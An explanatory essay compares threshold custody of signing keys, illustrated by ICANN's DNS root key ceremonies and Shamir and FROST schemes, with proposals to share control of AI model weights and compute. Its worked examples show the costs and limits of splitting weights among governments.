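# Why shared custody of signing keys differs from shared control of AI model weights and compute

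## What sharing control means for a key, a model and a cluster

In shared custody, several parties hold something valuable so that none of them can use it alone. For example, a bank vault may open only with two employees' keys. In computing, the parties usually share custody of a secret number, called a key. Organisations that depend on such a key have for years created and used it in key ceremonies, which are scripted, witnessed and recorded. Ceremonies like these protect the root key of the internet's naming system. More recently, some writers on AI governance have proposed that governments or companies share control of advanced AI in a similar way, by splitting access to the model between them or by making the chips run only with joint approval.

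Shared custody of signing keys carries over to model weights and compute less directly than it might seem, because a key, a model and a cluster differ in what it takes to use them and in what a thief or defector can keep afterwards.

### The key, the weights and the chips

A digital signature shows who issued a file and that nobody has changed it since. The signer has two matching numbers, one private and one public. Under the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets for federal agencies, the signer signs with the private number, called the signing key, and keeps it secret. Anyone can check the signature with the public number. Without the signing key, a person should be unable to produce a valid signature on a new message, however many old signatures they have collected.

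A relying party is a person, program or device that checks a signature before acting on it, such as a phone that installs an update only after checking the maker's signature. The phone needs the maker's public key to do this. Otherwise, as NIST points out, anyone with a matching private and public key could sign a message and claim that the President of the United States had signed it.

Signing keys are tiny. *EdDSA* (Josefsson and Liusvaara, 2017) specifies Ed25519, a common signature scheme whose signing key is 32 bytes of random data and whose signatures are 64 bytes. A key that small fits easily inside a hardware security module (HSM), a tamper-resistant device that holds the key and signs messages without releasing it. An organisation can therefore use a key for years without anyone seeing it.

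An AI model is mostly a long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. A model with a trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, about thirty billion times the size of an Ed25519 key. The weights are still only a file, though, and a copy works exactly as well as the original.

Running a finished model is called inference. The computer turns the user's text into numbers, multiplies them by the weights in one layer after another, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of a word. It picks one, adds it to the text and goes through the layers again for the next piece. Inference reads the weights repeatedly without changing them, while training also changes them. In training, the computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures how far the outputs were from the right ones, works out what small change to each weight would have reduced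 the error, and makes those changes. It repeats this with more batches for weeks or months.

Both jobs happen on clusters. A large training cluster has many thousands of specialised chips, mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), each with its own fast memory. A terabyte of weights normally does not fit on one chip, so engineers spread the model over several, with very fast links to pass intermediate results between them. Ordinary processors feed the chips data. Storage drives hold the training material and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals in case something crashes. The cluster also needs a power supply and cooling. People in the field call its computing capacity "compute". Nobody can stockpile compute, because time when the chips are idle cannot be used later.

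### Splitting a small secret

The mathematics of splitting a key is called secret sharing. *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979) starts from a textbook puzzle in which eleven scientists want to lock up their papers so that any six of them can open the cabinet but no five can. With padlocks, they need 462 locks and each scientist has to carry 252 keys, because for every group of five there must be a lock that none of them can open. Shamir replaced the locks with a curve, which in the simplest useful case is a straight line.

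Say the secret is 7, and Ana, Ben and Chloe want to hold it so that any two of them can recover it. This is a 2-of-3 threshold. In general, t-of-n means that any t of n parties can act together and fewer cannot. A group large enough to act is a quorum. A dealer picks a random slope, say 4, and draws the line y = 7 + 4x, whose height at x = 0 is the secret. Ana gets the height at x = 1, which is 11. Ben gets the height at x = 2, which is 15, and Chloe gets the height at x = 3, which is 19. Each of these three numbers is a share.

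Suppose Ana and Chloe combine their points. The line rises by 8 over the two steps between them, so its slope is 4, and one step back from Ana's 11 it is at 7. Any other pair would also get 7, because two points determine a line. Many lines pass through a single point, so Ben alone should learn nothing about that number.

Ben's share does tell him a little about the secret. If he knows that the slope is a whole number, he knows that two steps of it make an even number, so the secret differs from his 15 by an even number and must be odd. Shamir prevents this by doing the arithmetic modulo a prime number, so that numbers wrap round like the hours on a clock. With the prime 13, the count runs from 0 to 12 and starts again, and the three shares become 11, 2 and 6. Ana and Ben can still find the secret together. Going from 11 to 2 is a step of −9, which is the same as 4 on a clock of 13, and 11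 − 4 is 7. But Ben's share alone no longer rules out any secret from 0 to 12. A secret of 8 with a slope of 10 would also have given him 2 (8 + 20 is 28, which wraps round to 2), and every other possible secret has exactly one slope that gives the same share. Splitting a real key takes the same steps with an enormous prime. A threshold of three uses a parabola, which takes three points to determine, and higher thresholds use curves of higher degree.

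The dealer has seen the secret, of course, which is one reason why people make such a fuss over the ceremony.

One of Shamir's examples is a company that signs its cheques digitally. Each executive carries a magnetic card with one share of the key. The signing device accepts any three cards, assembles the key, signs the cheque and erases the key, so a dishonest executive needs two accomplices. But the device briefly holds the whole key, and everyone has to trust it to erase the key.

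Threshold signing removes that moment. NIST's *Multi-Party Threshold Cryptography* describes the general approach, in which the parties compute the result together from their shares and nobody reconstructs the key. The signature passes the same check as an ordinary one. Ed25519 helps because the final step of signing only multiplies the key by one number and adds another, and the parties can do both operations on shares that lie on a line. For instance, if Ana, Ben and Chloe each triple their share, they hold valid shares of three times the secret, without any of them learning the secret.

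### What a group may want

Sharing control can mean three things. It can mean that no party can use the key, model or cluster alone. It can mean that no party can block use alone, whether by refusing or by losing its share. Or it can mean that the group can stop use, even after it has begun.

A threshold prevents any one holder from using the key alone, so long as t is at least two. If t is smaller than n, it also mostly prevents any one holder from blocking the others. When Ben is on holiday, the other two can still sign under a 2-of-3 rule but not under a 3-of-3 rule. As Shamir pointed out, t and n can be chosen so that any sufficiently large majority can act while any sufficiently large minority can block.

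I say "mostly"-type guarantees deserve care because an absent holder and a dishonest one cause different trouble.

Suppose Chloe hands in a 5 when her share is 6. Combining it with Ana's 11 gives the wrong secret, 1, without any error in the arithmetic. If Ben adds his share, the three points no longer lie on one line, so the group can tell that a share is false, but not whose.

For this reason NIST's *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* uses two thresholds. One is the number of parties an attacker can compromise before some protection fails, and the other is the number of sound parties that must take part for the operation to succeed. Secrecy of the key, correctness of the output and availability can each fail at a different number of compromised parties. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) accepts submitted designs in which a malicious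 participant can abort a session, provided that availability is not a critical property. Such a scheme can protect the key well and still let one malicious participant delay the operation.

A threshold doesn't achieve the third aim, because it controls only how shares are combined, not what happens afterwards. If Ana and Ben recover the 7 on Monday and Chloe objects on Tuesday, Ana and Ben still know the number, even if all three then burn their shares. Threshold signing does better because no one ever holds the assembled key. Once two of the three refuse to take part, the group can produce no new signatures. The old signatures still pass the check, and getting relying parties to reject them takes a further arrangement.

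### A proposal with all three aims in it

In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill published *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* with Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of advanced AI. The note discusses how a group of countries might build artificial general intelligence (AGI) together. By AGI he means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. The note uses Intelsat, the intergovernmental organisation that began running communications satellites in the 1960s, as its model.

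The project would have nine founding members. Five (the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share intelligence, and the other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) are essential to the supply of advanced chips. Members would stop training frontier models outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to develop them. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle most questions. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders.

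Besides voting, the founding members would share custody of the model and the machines. The project would encrypt the weights and give each founding member a part, and decryption would require the agreement of two thirds of the founders, or six of the nine. Half of the compute would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leadership of every founding member could access.

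MacAskill says the split weights and the kill switches are both meant to guard against defection by the United States, for example if it took full control of the data centres after creating AGI. He treats theft by countries outside the project as a separate problem and calls for very strong information security to prevent it.

The weights would be split only "if technically feasible". The kill switches carry no such condition, but in a footnote to the newsletter version, Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, MacAskill concedes that the United States might well not accept them. He offers a milder variant, in which each founder owns a fixed fraction of the GPUs and can destroy its own if it thinks that others are breaking the agreement. In another footnote, he names Shamir's method, or something like it, as the way to split the weights. The draft treaty at the end of the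 note keeps the equal division of compute but mentions neither the split weights nor the switches.

MacAskill calls the note a work in progress, expects to be wrong about the specifics, and has since become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable at all. The note is still a good test case because it gives specific numbers and proposes all three kinds of control at once.

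The six-of-nine rule serves the first two aims. No founder, including the United States, could open the weights alone, and up to three founders could refuse or lose their parts without stopping the rest. The switches serve the third aim but conflict with the second. If each government can use a switch alone, any one of the nine can halt the project. If several must act together, the government of the country where the data centre is located has time to disconnect the switch while the others confer. The note does not specify which arrangement MacAskill intends.

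The proposal uses a method developed for small secrets. A signing key can do its job without leaving a device, so whoever controls the device or the shares controls the key's use. Model weights ordinarily have to be readable where they run, because the chip uses them in its calculations. If six founders agree to decrypt the weights, they are therefore agreeing to create a readable copy, quite possibly in an American data centre. Compute has no secret to split, and chips are useful only while they are running. How much of the control that a threshold provides over a key can it still provide over a model that someone has already decrypted, or over a cluster on one member's land?

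## How a signing-key ceremony works

Shared custody works well for signing keys, and the root key of the internet's domain name system (DNS) is probably the best-documented example. The DNS turns names such as example.org into the numerical addresses of computers. The root zone, at the top of the DNS, lists where to find the directories for .com, .org, .jp and so on. Machines called resolvers look up names for other computers. A forger who altered the answers on their way to a resolver could send a bank's customers to a fake site, so the root zone has carried digital signatures since 2010. A resolver that checks these signatures is called a relying party. It starts with one public key it already has and checks the signatures at each level from the root down to the name it wants.

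Two organisations sign the root zone. Verisign, which publishes the zone, signs its contents with a working key that it replaces every three months. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which coordinates the naming system, holds the root key and uses it only to sign the list of currently valid keys, including Verisign's. Duane Wessels of Verisign explains this division in CircleID's *Verisign's Role in Securing the DNS Through Key Signing Ceremonies*. Verisign needs its working key whenever the zone changes and can replace it fairly easily. The root key is hard to replace because every resolver that checks signatures has to update its copy of the public half. ICANN therefore keeps the root key locked up and takes it out about four times a year for a ceremony.

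### Two sites, two safes and seven people

ICANN keeps the hardware security modules (HSMs) containing the root key in El Segundo, California, and Culpeper, Virginia, and either site can take over for the other. Both are in the United States. In APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025), a keyholder who regularly participates worries that government action could shut foreign participants out of both sites, and raises the idea of a site near ICANN's offices in Geneva or Singapore.

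IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Procedure* (2022) describes the nested locked areas at each site. (IANA is the part of ICANN that manages the root zone, and KSK, short for key signing key, is the official name of the root key.) The ceremony room is beyond three outer areas, and nobody may be alone in it. A cage that opens only from the ceremony room contains two safes, one for the HSMs and one for deposit boxes that hold smart cards in sealed bags. The HSM signs only after enough of those cards have been inserted.

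| Role | Drawn from | What the person holds | How many must take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceremony administrator | Staff | Access to the cage, with a witness, and one of the two keys to every deposit box | 1 |
| Internal witness | Staff | Access to the cage, with the administrator | 1 |
| Controller of the equipment safe | Staff | The combination | 1 of 2 |
| Controller of the credentials safe | Staff | The combination | 1 of 2 |
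| Crypto Officer | Outside volunteers | The other key to one deposit box | 3 of 7 |
| Recovery Key Share Holder | Outside volunteers | A share of the key that decrypts the backups | 5 of 7, in an emergency |

Accessing and using the key therefore takes at least seven people. ICANN's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2025) puts the chance that colluders could fill all the necessary roles at less than one in a million, if 5% of the people in trusted roles are dishonest. At that rate, with two people in each of the four staff roles, the chance that at least one person in a given role is dishonest is 9.75%. The chance that at least three of the seven Crypto Officers are dishonest is about 0.38%. Multiplying the probabilities for all four staff roles and the officers gives about one in three million, which is consistent with ICANN's figure.

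But this assumes that people become dishonest independently. The administrators, witnesses and safe controllers are all staff, so one order from management could reach all of them. If they all obeyed, only the Crypto Officers would remain as a check, and the chance would rise to about one in 270.

The Crypto Officers come from the internet's technical community and are not allowed to belong to ICANN, the affiliate that runs IANA, or Verisign. Each officer takes home the key to a deposit box, but the smart card stays in ICANN's safe. The card's PIN adds little security because IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) sets it to 11223344 for every card and publishes it. If signatures are about to expire and the officers cannot come, IANA's *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) instructs staff to drill the boxes open and film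 the event.

The three-of-seven rule depends partly on locks that the staff could break. Breaking them would leave damaged boxes, door logs and video as evidence, and the officers would find their sealed bags missing or open at the next ceremony. The outside officers make it hard for ICANN to use the key secretly, but they cannot physically prevent ICANN from using it without them.

Recovery relies more on mathematics. Each site keeps encrypted backups of the root key in its equipment safe. An HSM has used secret sharing to split the key that decrypts them into seven shares, any five of which can rebuild it. The Recovery Key Share Holders keep their cards in bank deposit boxes or similar places near their homes, and prove once a year that they still have them. It makes sense for this threshold to be higher than the one for signing, because recovery should almost never happen and anyone with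 five shares and a backup could load the root key into their own HSM.

### From the request to the signatures

IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 60* (2026) documents a session held in El Segundo on 11 February 2026 mainly to sign Verisign's working key for the quarter beginning on 1 April. Aaron Foley, who manages the keys at IANA, had announced the date the previous August in *KSK Ceremony 60* (2025) and reserved 12 February as a backup.

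A month or two before each ceremony, Verisign prepares a signing request, a file with the public keys it wants ICANN to sign. The file divides the quarter into nine slots of about ten days and lists the keys for each. Every signature is valid for 21 days, so it overlaps with the next. In the last quarter of 2022, for example, the first signature ran from 1 to 22 October and the second from 11 October to 1 November.

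During the ceremony, the administrator follows a script, and the internal witness checks each step against it and records any departure. The safe controllers open the safes. To open a deposit box, a Crypto Officer turns one key and the administrator turns the other. Three officers are enough, but IANA's *Key Ceremony Roles* sets a target of at least four, in case somebody cannot do the job.

Staff then start a laptop from a DVD, so that nothing from an earlier session remains in its software, and connect it by cable to the HSM. Neither machine is on any network. Once three officers' cards have gone into the HSM one after another, it is ready to sign. The administrator plugs in a memory stick with Verisign's request. The signing program checks the file and displays the nine pairs of dates and the identifying numbers of the keys. It also checks that Verisign has signed each list with the private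 half of its own key, which proves that Verisign has the key it wants approved.

The people in the room still need to know that the file on the memory stick is the one that Verisign sent. They check its fingerprint, or hash, a short number calculated from the file in such a way that nobody can feasibly make a different file with the same fingerprint. The ceremony uses a SHA-256 hash, which is 32 bytes long. The program translates each byte into a word from a fixed list, and in Wessels's example the words begin "ringbolt sardonic preshrunk dinosaur". A Verisign representative proves their identity and employment, then reads out the 32 words from Verisign's own copy of the request while everyone else follows on the screen. Two-syllable and three-syllable words alternate, so a skipped word is easy to hear. If anyone had altered the file, the words would almost certainly be quite different. The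 administrator tells the program to continue only when the words match.

The HSM makes the signatures, and the laptop saves them to a memory stick. The root key stays inside the HSM. Staff then switch the HSM off, which again takes three cards. Preferably, some of these are cards that were not used to switch it on, so that they get tested too. Staff put everything back in sealed, numbered bags and return the bags to the safes. IANA sends the signatures to Verisign, usually the next day, and Verisign checks them again before publishing them slot by slot.

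IANA streams the ceremony live and records it with three audit cameras. For the February session it published the footage, the script with the witness's notes, the laptop's software with its fingerprint, and the logs from the laptop and the HSM. According to *Root DNSSEC KSK Ceremony 60 Materials* (Foley, 2026), all this was online by 19 February, eight days after the ceremony. The signing program ran three times, to allow for different outcomes of a root key replacement then under way, and the logs of what the root key signed come to about 13 kilobytes per run. An independent accounting firm also audits the operation every year.

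Departures from the script are common. A Crypto Officer writing for LACNIC, the internet registry for Latin America and the Caribbean, reported that the April 2025 ceremony was the first in two years without one. A long list of departures is somewhat reassuring, because it suggests that the witnesses record even minor ones.

Witnesses cannot see inside the HSM, so even a correctly performed ceremony would probably not reveal a hidden flaw in the device. ICANN therefore relies on certified devices and compares their serial numbers and sealed packaging with information from the manufacturer. It also has outside reviewers examine critical parts of its own signing software.

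### Seven weeks to spare

The February ceremony took place 49 days before anyone needed the signatures. ICANN requires each ceremony to happen at least 33 days before the quarter begins, so if the session had failed, ICANN could have tried again as early as the next day and as late as 27 February.

Users would have noticed nothing for even longer, because the last signature from the previous quarter, if it followed the usual pattern, would have been valid until 12 April, 60 days after the ceremony.

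The figure of 33 days seems to come from the worst case, in which staff open the safes and find that the key is permanently lost. ICANN allows itself 48 hours to generate a new root key and publish its public half, and promises resolver operators at least 30 days to install it. The 48 hours and the 30-day minimum add up to 32 days, one day less than the figure.

This slack helps only when ICANN is unable to sign. A thief with a copy of the root key could sign a false list of keys immediately, and the two months left on the genuine signatures would not prevent it.

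### A jammed safe and a pandemic

ICANN needed the slack twice in 2020. On 11 February, the day before a ceremony in El Segundo, staff found during routine maintenance that they could not open one of the safes. IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020) announced that a security mechanism had failed but the contents were in no danger. Kim Davies, the head of IANA, mentioned in *Rescheduling Root KSK Ceremony 40* (2020) that the ceremony might move to the replica site in Virginia.

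In the end the ceremony stayed in California. Repairs began on the Friday morning, and on the Saturday afternoon Davies (2020), in *Root KSK Ceremony 40 scheduled for 0000 UTC*, reported that the safe was open and a new lock was being installed. The ceremony was due to start about two hours later, a little over three days behind schedule. ICANN still had twelve days before its own deadline and more than six weeks before the quarter began. Nobody had tried to steal anything, but the safe had locked out the people authorized to open it. Every extra lock adds this risk.

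The pandemic was harder, because no one knew when the Crypto Officers could travel again. In late March Davies set out some options on a mailing list. One was to use three officers' cards in their absence, either by having them send in their deposit-box keys or by drilling the boxes. Myasoedov advised against this, saying it would "shatter confidence" in the whole model.

ICANN still went ahead with the milder form of the ceremony. According to Digital Watch's *ICANN announced modified DNS root zone key-signing key ceremony*, four of the outside representatives sent their deposit-box keys to the staff, who acted as their surrogates with as few people in the room as possible. The Register (2020) reported that the ceremony moved from Virginia to California because the staff were there.

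On 23 April 2020, IANA made signatures for three calendar quarters at once, as its *Root KSK Ceremony 41* (2020) records. The normal rules do not allow signatures that expire more than 180 days ahead, but IANA had changed its policy on 7 April so that it could make them in an emergency and hold them back. ICANN's *SKR 2020-Q4 Has been Transmitted to Verisign* shows that it then released them one quarter at a time, at roughly the usual dates.

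Myasoedov's objection has some merit. During that session, everyone holding the officers' keys worked for the organisation the officers were there to watch. But the officers had sent their keys willingly, ICANN announced the change beforehand, and anyone could watch the broadcast. Although the threshold depended on trust in ICANN for that afternoon, the evidence of what ICANN did with the key was about as good as before. ICANN could also get through most of a year with this one compromise, because a signature made in April still works in December.

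### Unlocking a whole key, or never having one

"Three of seven" can describe two different designs. At the root, three cards unlock a device that contains the whole key, whereas in threshold signing the whole key need not exist anywhere.

Schnorr signatures, the family to which Ed25519 belongs, show how this is possible. The signing key is a number x. The public key is X = x·G, where G is a fixed point on a curve that everybody knows. Multiplying G by a number is easy, but working backwards from X to x is infeasible when the numbers are large enough. To sign a message, the signer picks a fresh random number r and works out R = r·G. The signer then calculates c, a fingerprint of R, X and the message together, and finally

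s = r + c·x

with the arithmetic wrapping round at a large prime, as on Shamir's clock. The signature consists of R and s. To check it, a relying party calculates c in the same way and tests whether s·G = R + c·X. This holds for a genuine signature because multiplying both sides of the signing equation by G gives exactly that, and the relying party never needs r or x.

If x is again 7 on a clock of 13, r is 2 and c is 6, then s is 2 + 42 = 44, which wraps round to 5. An eavesdropper who sees s and c cannot work out the key from these alone, because every possible key has an r that would give the same s. For example, a key of 8 with an r of 9 would also give 5. The eavesdropper sees R too, but getting from R to r is as hard as getting from X to x.

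The protection lasts only as long as r is fresh. Suppose the signer uses r = 2 again for a second message, for which c is 4. The new s is 2 + 28 = 30, which wraps round to 4. Subtracting the second signature from the first cancels r and leaves 1 = 2·x. On a clock of 13, the only number that doubles to 1 is 7, so the eavesdropper has the key. (Ed25519 avoids the danger by calculating r from a secret and the message, so that different messages get different values.)

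Now let Ana and Ben share the key, so that x = x1 + x2. Ana holds 3 and Ben holds 4. Each picks a random number, say 5 for Ana and 10 for Ben, and they publish the matching points R1 and R2, which add up to R. Both can then calculate c, and each makes a partial signature:

s1 = r1 + c·x1 and s2 = r2 + c·x2

These add up to (r1 + r2) + c·(x1 + x2), which is r + c·x. With the numbers above, Ana gets 5 + 18 = 23, or 10 on the clock, and Ben gets 10 + 24 = 34, or 8. The sum is 18, which wraps round to 5, the same s that a single signer got. Ana's random number hides her 3 from Ben just as r hid x from the eavesdropper.

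Ana and Ben can even choose their halves separately. They add up the public points x1·G and x2·G to get the public key, and neither of them ever knows x. (Each must prove that they know their own half, or else Ben could wait for Ana's point and choose his to cancel it out.)

Everyone must sign in this version. For a threshold such as 2-of-3, the parties use shares that lie on a line, as in Shamir's scheme. Each signer multiplies their share by a weight that depends on who else is signing. On the clock of 13, Ana's share was 11 and Ben's was 2. If they sign together, Ana's weight is 2 and Ben's is −1, so their weighted shares add up to 22 − 2 = 20, which wraps round to 7. The weighted shares then replace x1 and x2.

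FROST, the best-known protocol of this kind, takes two rounds. Connolly, Komlo, Goldberg and colleagues specified it in 2024 in RFC 9591, from the Internet Research Task Force. In the first round each signer commits to two fresh random numbers, and in the second each sends a partial signature. FROST combines the two numbers in a proportion that depends on the message and on everyone's commitments. Without this step, a dishonest signer could open many sessions at once and combine the answers into a signature on a message the others never approved. If a signer sends a bad partial signature, the others can identify the sender but have to start again. RFC 9591 describes in an appendix how a dealer can create the shares and leaves methods without a dealer to other documents.

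NIST does not yet have a standard for threshold signing. In its 2026 call, Brandão and Peralta invite teams to submit threshold versions of signature schemes that NIST already approves, including EdDSA, as material for later recommendations. Even with a standard, ICANN would have to change its key type to use FROST, because the root key uses RSA, an older scheme for which threshold signing works differently.

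A thief who extracts the key from one of ICANN's HSMs has all of it, whereas under a 3-of-7 threshold scheme the thief would have to break into three holders' machines. The threshold scheme also requires three holders to take part in every signature. With ICANN's HSM, three cards switch it on for a session, and it then signs whatever the laptop sends until somebody switches it off, which is why IANA requires enough officers to stay in the room the whole time.

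Key holders can take part from different countries, but without a shared screen, each has to check the message on their own machine. A holder who approves messages without checking them adds very little protection.

### What makes shared custody of a key work

Seven properties make the arrangement work for a signing key:

1. Use without exposure. The key does its whole job inside an HSM, or as separate shares, and only signatures come out. Someone who has attended twenty ceremonies still cannot make a signature at home.
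2. A narrow output. The root key signs lists of keys for one zone, and each signature expires after 21 days, so a mistaken signature can do only one kind of harm and not for long.
3. An act that people can check beforehand. The request is complete before the ceremony starts, its fingerprint fits into 32 words, and everyone knows what a signature on it will do.
4. Few and countable copies. The root key exists in a small number of numbered devices and backups in two buildings, so an inventory can show that one is missing.
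5. Slack in time. A session can fail, and staff can spend two days getting into a safe, without any effect on users. If ICANN expects a longer interruption, it can sign further ahead.
6. A replaceable secret. ICANN can generate a new root key, and once resolvers stop trusting the old one, a stolen copy of it is worth very little. The change is slow and awkward, but it is possible.
7. Witnesses who can see what matters. An attentive person with no special equipment can check the seals, compare the words on the screen and watch the administrator give the order to sign.

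## Storing weights so that no party can open them alone

Weights are easiest to put under shared custody while they are in storage, because nobody needs to read them then. The parties can encrypt the file with a short secret, called the data key, then split that key into shares and choose how many shares are needed to open the file. ICANN protects its backups of the root key this way, and the method works just as well on a file the size of a model.

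A cipher uses the data key to generate a stream of random-looking numbers as long as the file, and adds one of them to each number in the file. In arithmetic modulo 13, as in the Shamir example, if three weights are 3, 9 and 12 and the stream begins 5, 11 and 4, the encrypted values are 8, 7 and 3. Anyone with the data key can generate the same stream and subtract it to recover the weights, but the file is useless without the key. A typical data key is 32 bytes long, whether the model takes up a gigabyte or a terabyte.

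In MacAskill's proposal, any six of nine founding members can open the weights. A threshold of six needs a curve of degree five, so a dealer uses the data key and five random numbers to define the curve, then gives each member its height at one point. Each share is about as long as the key, plus a byte to identify its point. The nine shares total about 300 bytes.

### Splitting the key or splitting the weights

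In MacAskill's note for Forethought, the founders would hold parts that could be pieces of the data key or pieces of the weights themselves, which are far larger.

To split the weights of a 1 TB model by Shamir's method, the dealer would cut them into about 31 billion blocks of 32 bytes and treat each block as a separate secret, with its own five random numbers. Each founder would receive one number per block, so each share would be as large as the model. The nine shares would take up 9 TB in total, and six founders would have to bring 6 TB to one place to recover the 1 TB model.

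No scheme can make these shares smaller without revealing something about the file. If five founders pool their shares and learn nothing, every possible file of the same length as the original must still be consistent with what they have, so the sixth share must determine which one is correct. A half-terabyte share has far fewer possible values than a one-terabyte file, so the five could rule out almost all possible files without the sixth share.

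Plain chunks are smaller. If each founder took a ninth of the file, each chunk would be 111 GB, but the founders would need all nine to rebuild the model, so any founder could block the others. A six-of-nine rule with plain chunks requires founders to hold some of the same chunks. This is the same problem as Shamir's puzzle of the padlocked cabinet, with chunks in place of locks. Nine founders can form 126 different groups of five, so the dealer cuts the file into 126 chunks, matches each chunk to a different group, and gives it to the four founders outside that group. Each founder ends up with 56 chunks, or 444 GB.

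Any five founders would have 125 of the 126 chunks, more than 99% of the model. One missing key keeps a cabinet shut, but if the missing weights were scattered thinly through the layers, the five could probably set them to zero, train the model a little more and have something that works nearly as well. Even a single founder could read 44% of the weights. The research organisation RAND (2024) also noted that someone might infer a model's architecture, or how its layers fit together, from the structure of the weights.

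The file can be divided more efficiently if it is encrypted first. Shamir's curve for a threshold of six is defined by six numbers, the secret and five random ones. If the dealer instead uses six blocks of the encrypted file, any six of the nine founders can still recover all the blocks from their heights on the curve, and each founder stores only a sixth of the file. Without random numbers, the pieces reveal something about the data they encode, but those data are already encrypted.

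| Method for a 1 TB model, 6-of-9 unless stated | Each founder stores | All nine store | What any five can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt the file, split the data key | 33 bytes, plus a copy of the file if wanted | About 300 bytes, plus 1 TB per copy | Nothing |
| Split the weights by Shamir's method | 1 TB | 9 TB | Nothing |
| Nine plain chunks (needs all nine) | 111 GB | 1 TB | 56% |
| 126 overlapping plain chunks | 444 GB | 4 TB | Over 99% |
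| Encrypt, split the data key and spread the encrypted file | 167 GB and 33 bytes | 1.5 TB | Nothing |

Shamir's method needs a manageable amount of storage for a single finished model, since nine terabytes fit on one large hard drive. Unlike encryption, it also does not rely on a cipher that someone might break in twenty years. Moving the shares is harder than storing them, and both become harder for a developer that wants to protect hundreds of checkpoints. Splitting the data key instead is so much more convenient that most groups would presumably choose it.

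### A terabyte behind 32 bytes

RAND's analysis relies partly on the assumption that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, which makes copying them easier to notice or prevent. RAND contrasted this with the model's architecture, which is small enough for an engineer to memorize and take with them.

A data key is that small too. It is the same length as the fingerprint that Verisign's representative reads out at a root key ceremony, so a dishonest insider could dictate it over the telephone in 32 words. If all nine founders keep a copy of the encrypted file, as they might for safety, the file is already in nine countries and its terabyte size no longer slows a thief down. Anyone who gets the data key and one copy has the whole model.

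Theft of the data key would also be harder to notice than theft of a signing key. A forger has to show a signature to a relying party, and somebody may realise that the real holder never made it. A thief with the data key can decrypt the file in private without sending a request to the quorum, and the founders will still find all nine shares in their sealed bags at the next inspection.

Splitting the encrypted file among the founders helps for a while, because a thief would then need pieces from six of them as well as the data key. But the first time the founders open the model, somebody has to collect those pieces. If that person keeps the encrypted file, the data key is once again the model's only protection.

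The founders can at least avoid assembling any secret that protects more than one file. Suppose Ana and Ben again hold halves x1 and x2 of a private key x, with the public key X = x·G. The machine that encrypts the weights picks a random number r and calculates the data key from the point r·X. It saves R = r·G next to the encrypted file, then erases r and the data key. To open the file, Ana calculates x1·R and Ben calculates x2·R, and they add the results:

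x1·R + x2·R = x·R = x·r·G = r·X

This is the point the machine started from, so the two holders can work out the data key. Neither learns the other's half, and the halves still protect every other file. A six-of-nine version uses shares on a curve, with the same kind of weighting as in threshold signing. Similar designs exist outside AI. A draft specification for encrypted vaults from DIDComm, which deals with secure messaging between software agents, includes an option that makes data, or the key that encrypts them, readable only after a set number of approvals.

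Joint decryption still differs from threshold signing, because each session produces a data key, which opens that file for good.

The opposite danger is losing too many shares. Under a six-of-nine rule, if any four founders lose or destroy their shares, nobody can read the model unless another copy exists. ICANN could replace a lost root key within weeks, but a lost model would have to be trained again. RAND quoted reported costs of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, both 2023 models.

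Regular checks greatly reduce the risk. Suppose each founder independently has a 2% chance of losing its share each year. If nobody checks for ten years, the chance that at least four shares are lost is about one in 15. Checking every year and replacing missing shares cuts the ten-year chance of losing the model to about one in 5,400. ICANN's yearly check on its Recovery Key Share Holders would also suit the holders of a data key.

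### What happened before the split

All of this protects the weights from the moment of encryption, and by then somebody has already had them in readable form.

Two custodians can create a signing key by choosing their halves separately, so the whole key never has to exist in one place. Cryptographers call this distributed key generation. Model weights, by contrast, come out of months of training on somebody's cluster. If a training run lasts 90 days and engineers save a checkpoint every six hours, they make 360 checkpoints, and the later ones are nearly as good as the finished model. Engineers also copy weights to other machines for testing. When the custodians encrypt the weights and split the key, they may be protecting only one copy out of several hundred.

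They could still check a good deal. The simplest measure is to witness the encryption, as people witness the signing of the root zone. An HSM generates the data key, a computer with no network connection encrypts the weights, and everyone compares the original file's fingerprint with the one in the developer's records. Before anybody leaves, the computer can test all nine shares at once, because any six determine a curve of degree five and the other three must lie on it. It can then rebuild the data key from the shares, decrypt the file and compare fingerprints again before staff wipe the computer.

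A matching fingerprint proves that the file is the one in the records, but not that it is the best model the developer has. A dishonest developer could hand over a checkpoint from a few weeks before training ended and keep the finished weights, so the founders would want to test the model's abilities before encrypting it.

The records themselves could be made harder to falsify afterwards. Sharif's Internet-Draft, a proposal that anyone can submit to the body that sets internet standards, defines a chain of signed records for AI models. One record contains a single fingerprint calculated from the fingerprints of all the training documents. Another is a signature over the fingerprint of the weights. Each record includes the fingerprint of the one before, so replacing an early record breaks the later links. But a record that was false when signed would still pass unless someone independent had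 watched the training.

Trusted hardware could do some of the monitoring. In attested training, the chips would sign a statement about the software they were running, and the founders could insist on software that encrypts every checkpoint before saving it. They would have to agree on this before training began. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026) propose a related requirement in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, for AI companies facing the most capable foreign governments. AI chips would decrypt data only internally and encrypt it again before the host computer could reach it. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current commercial chips fall short of what they ask for.

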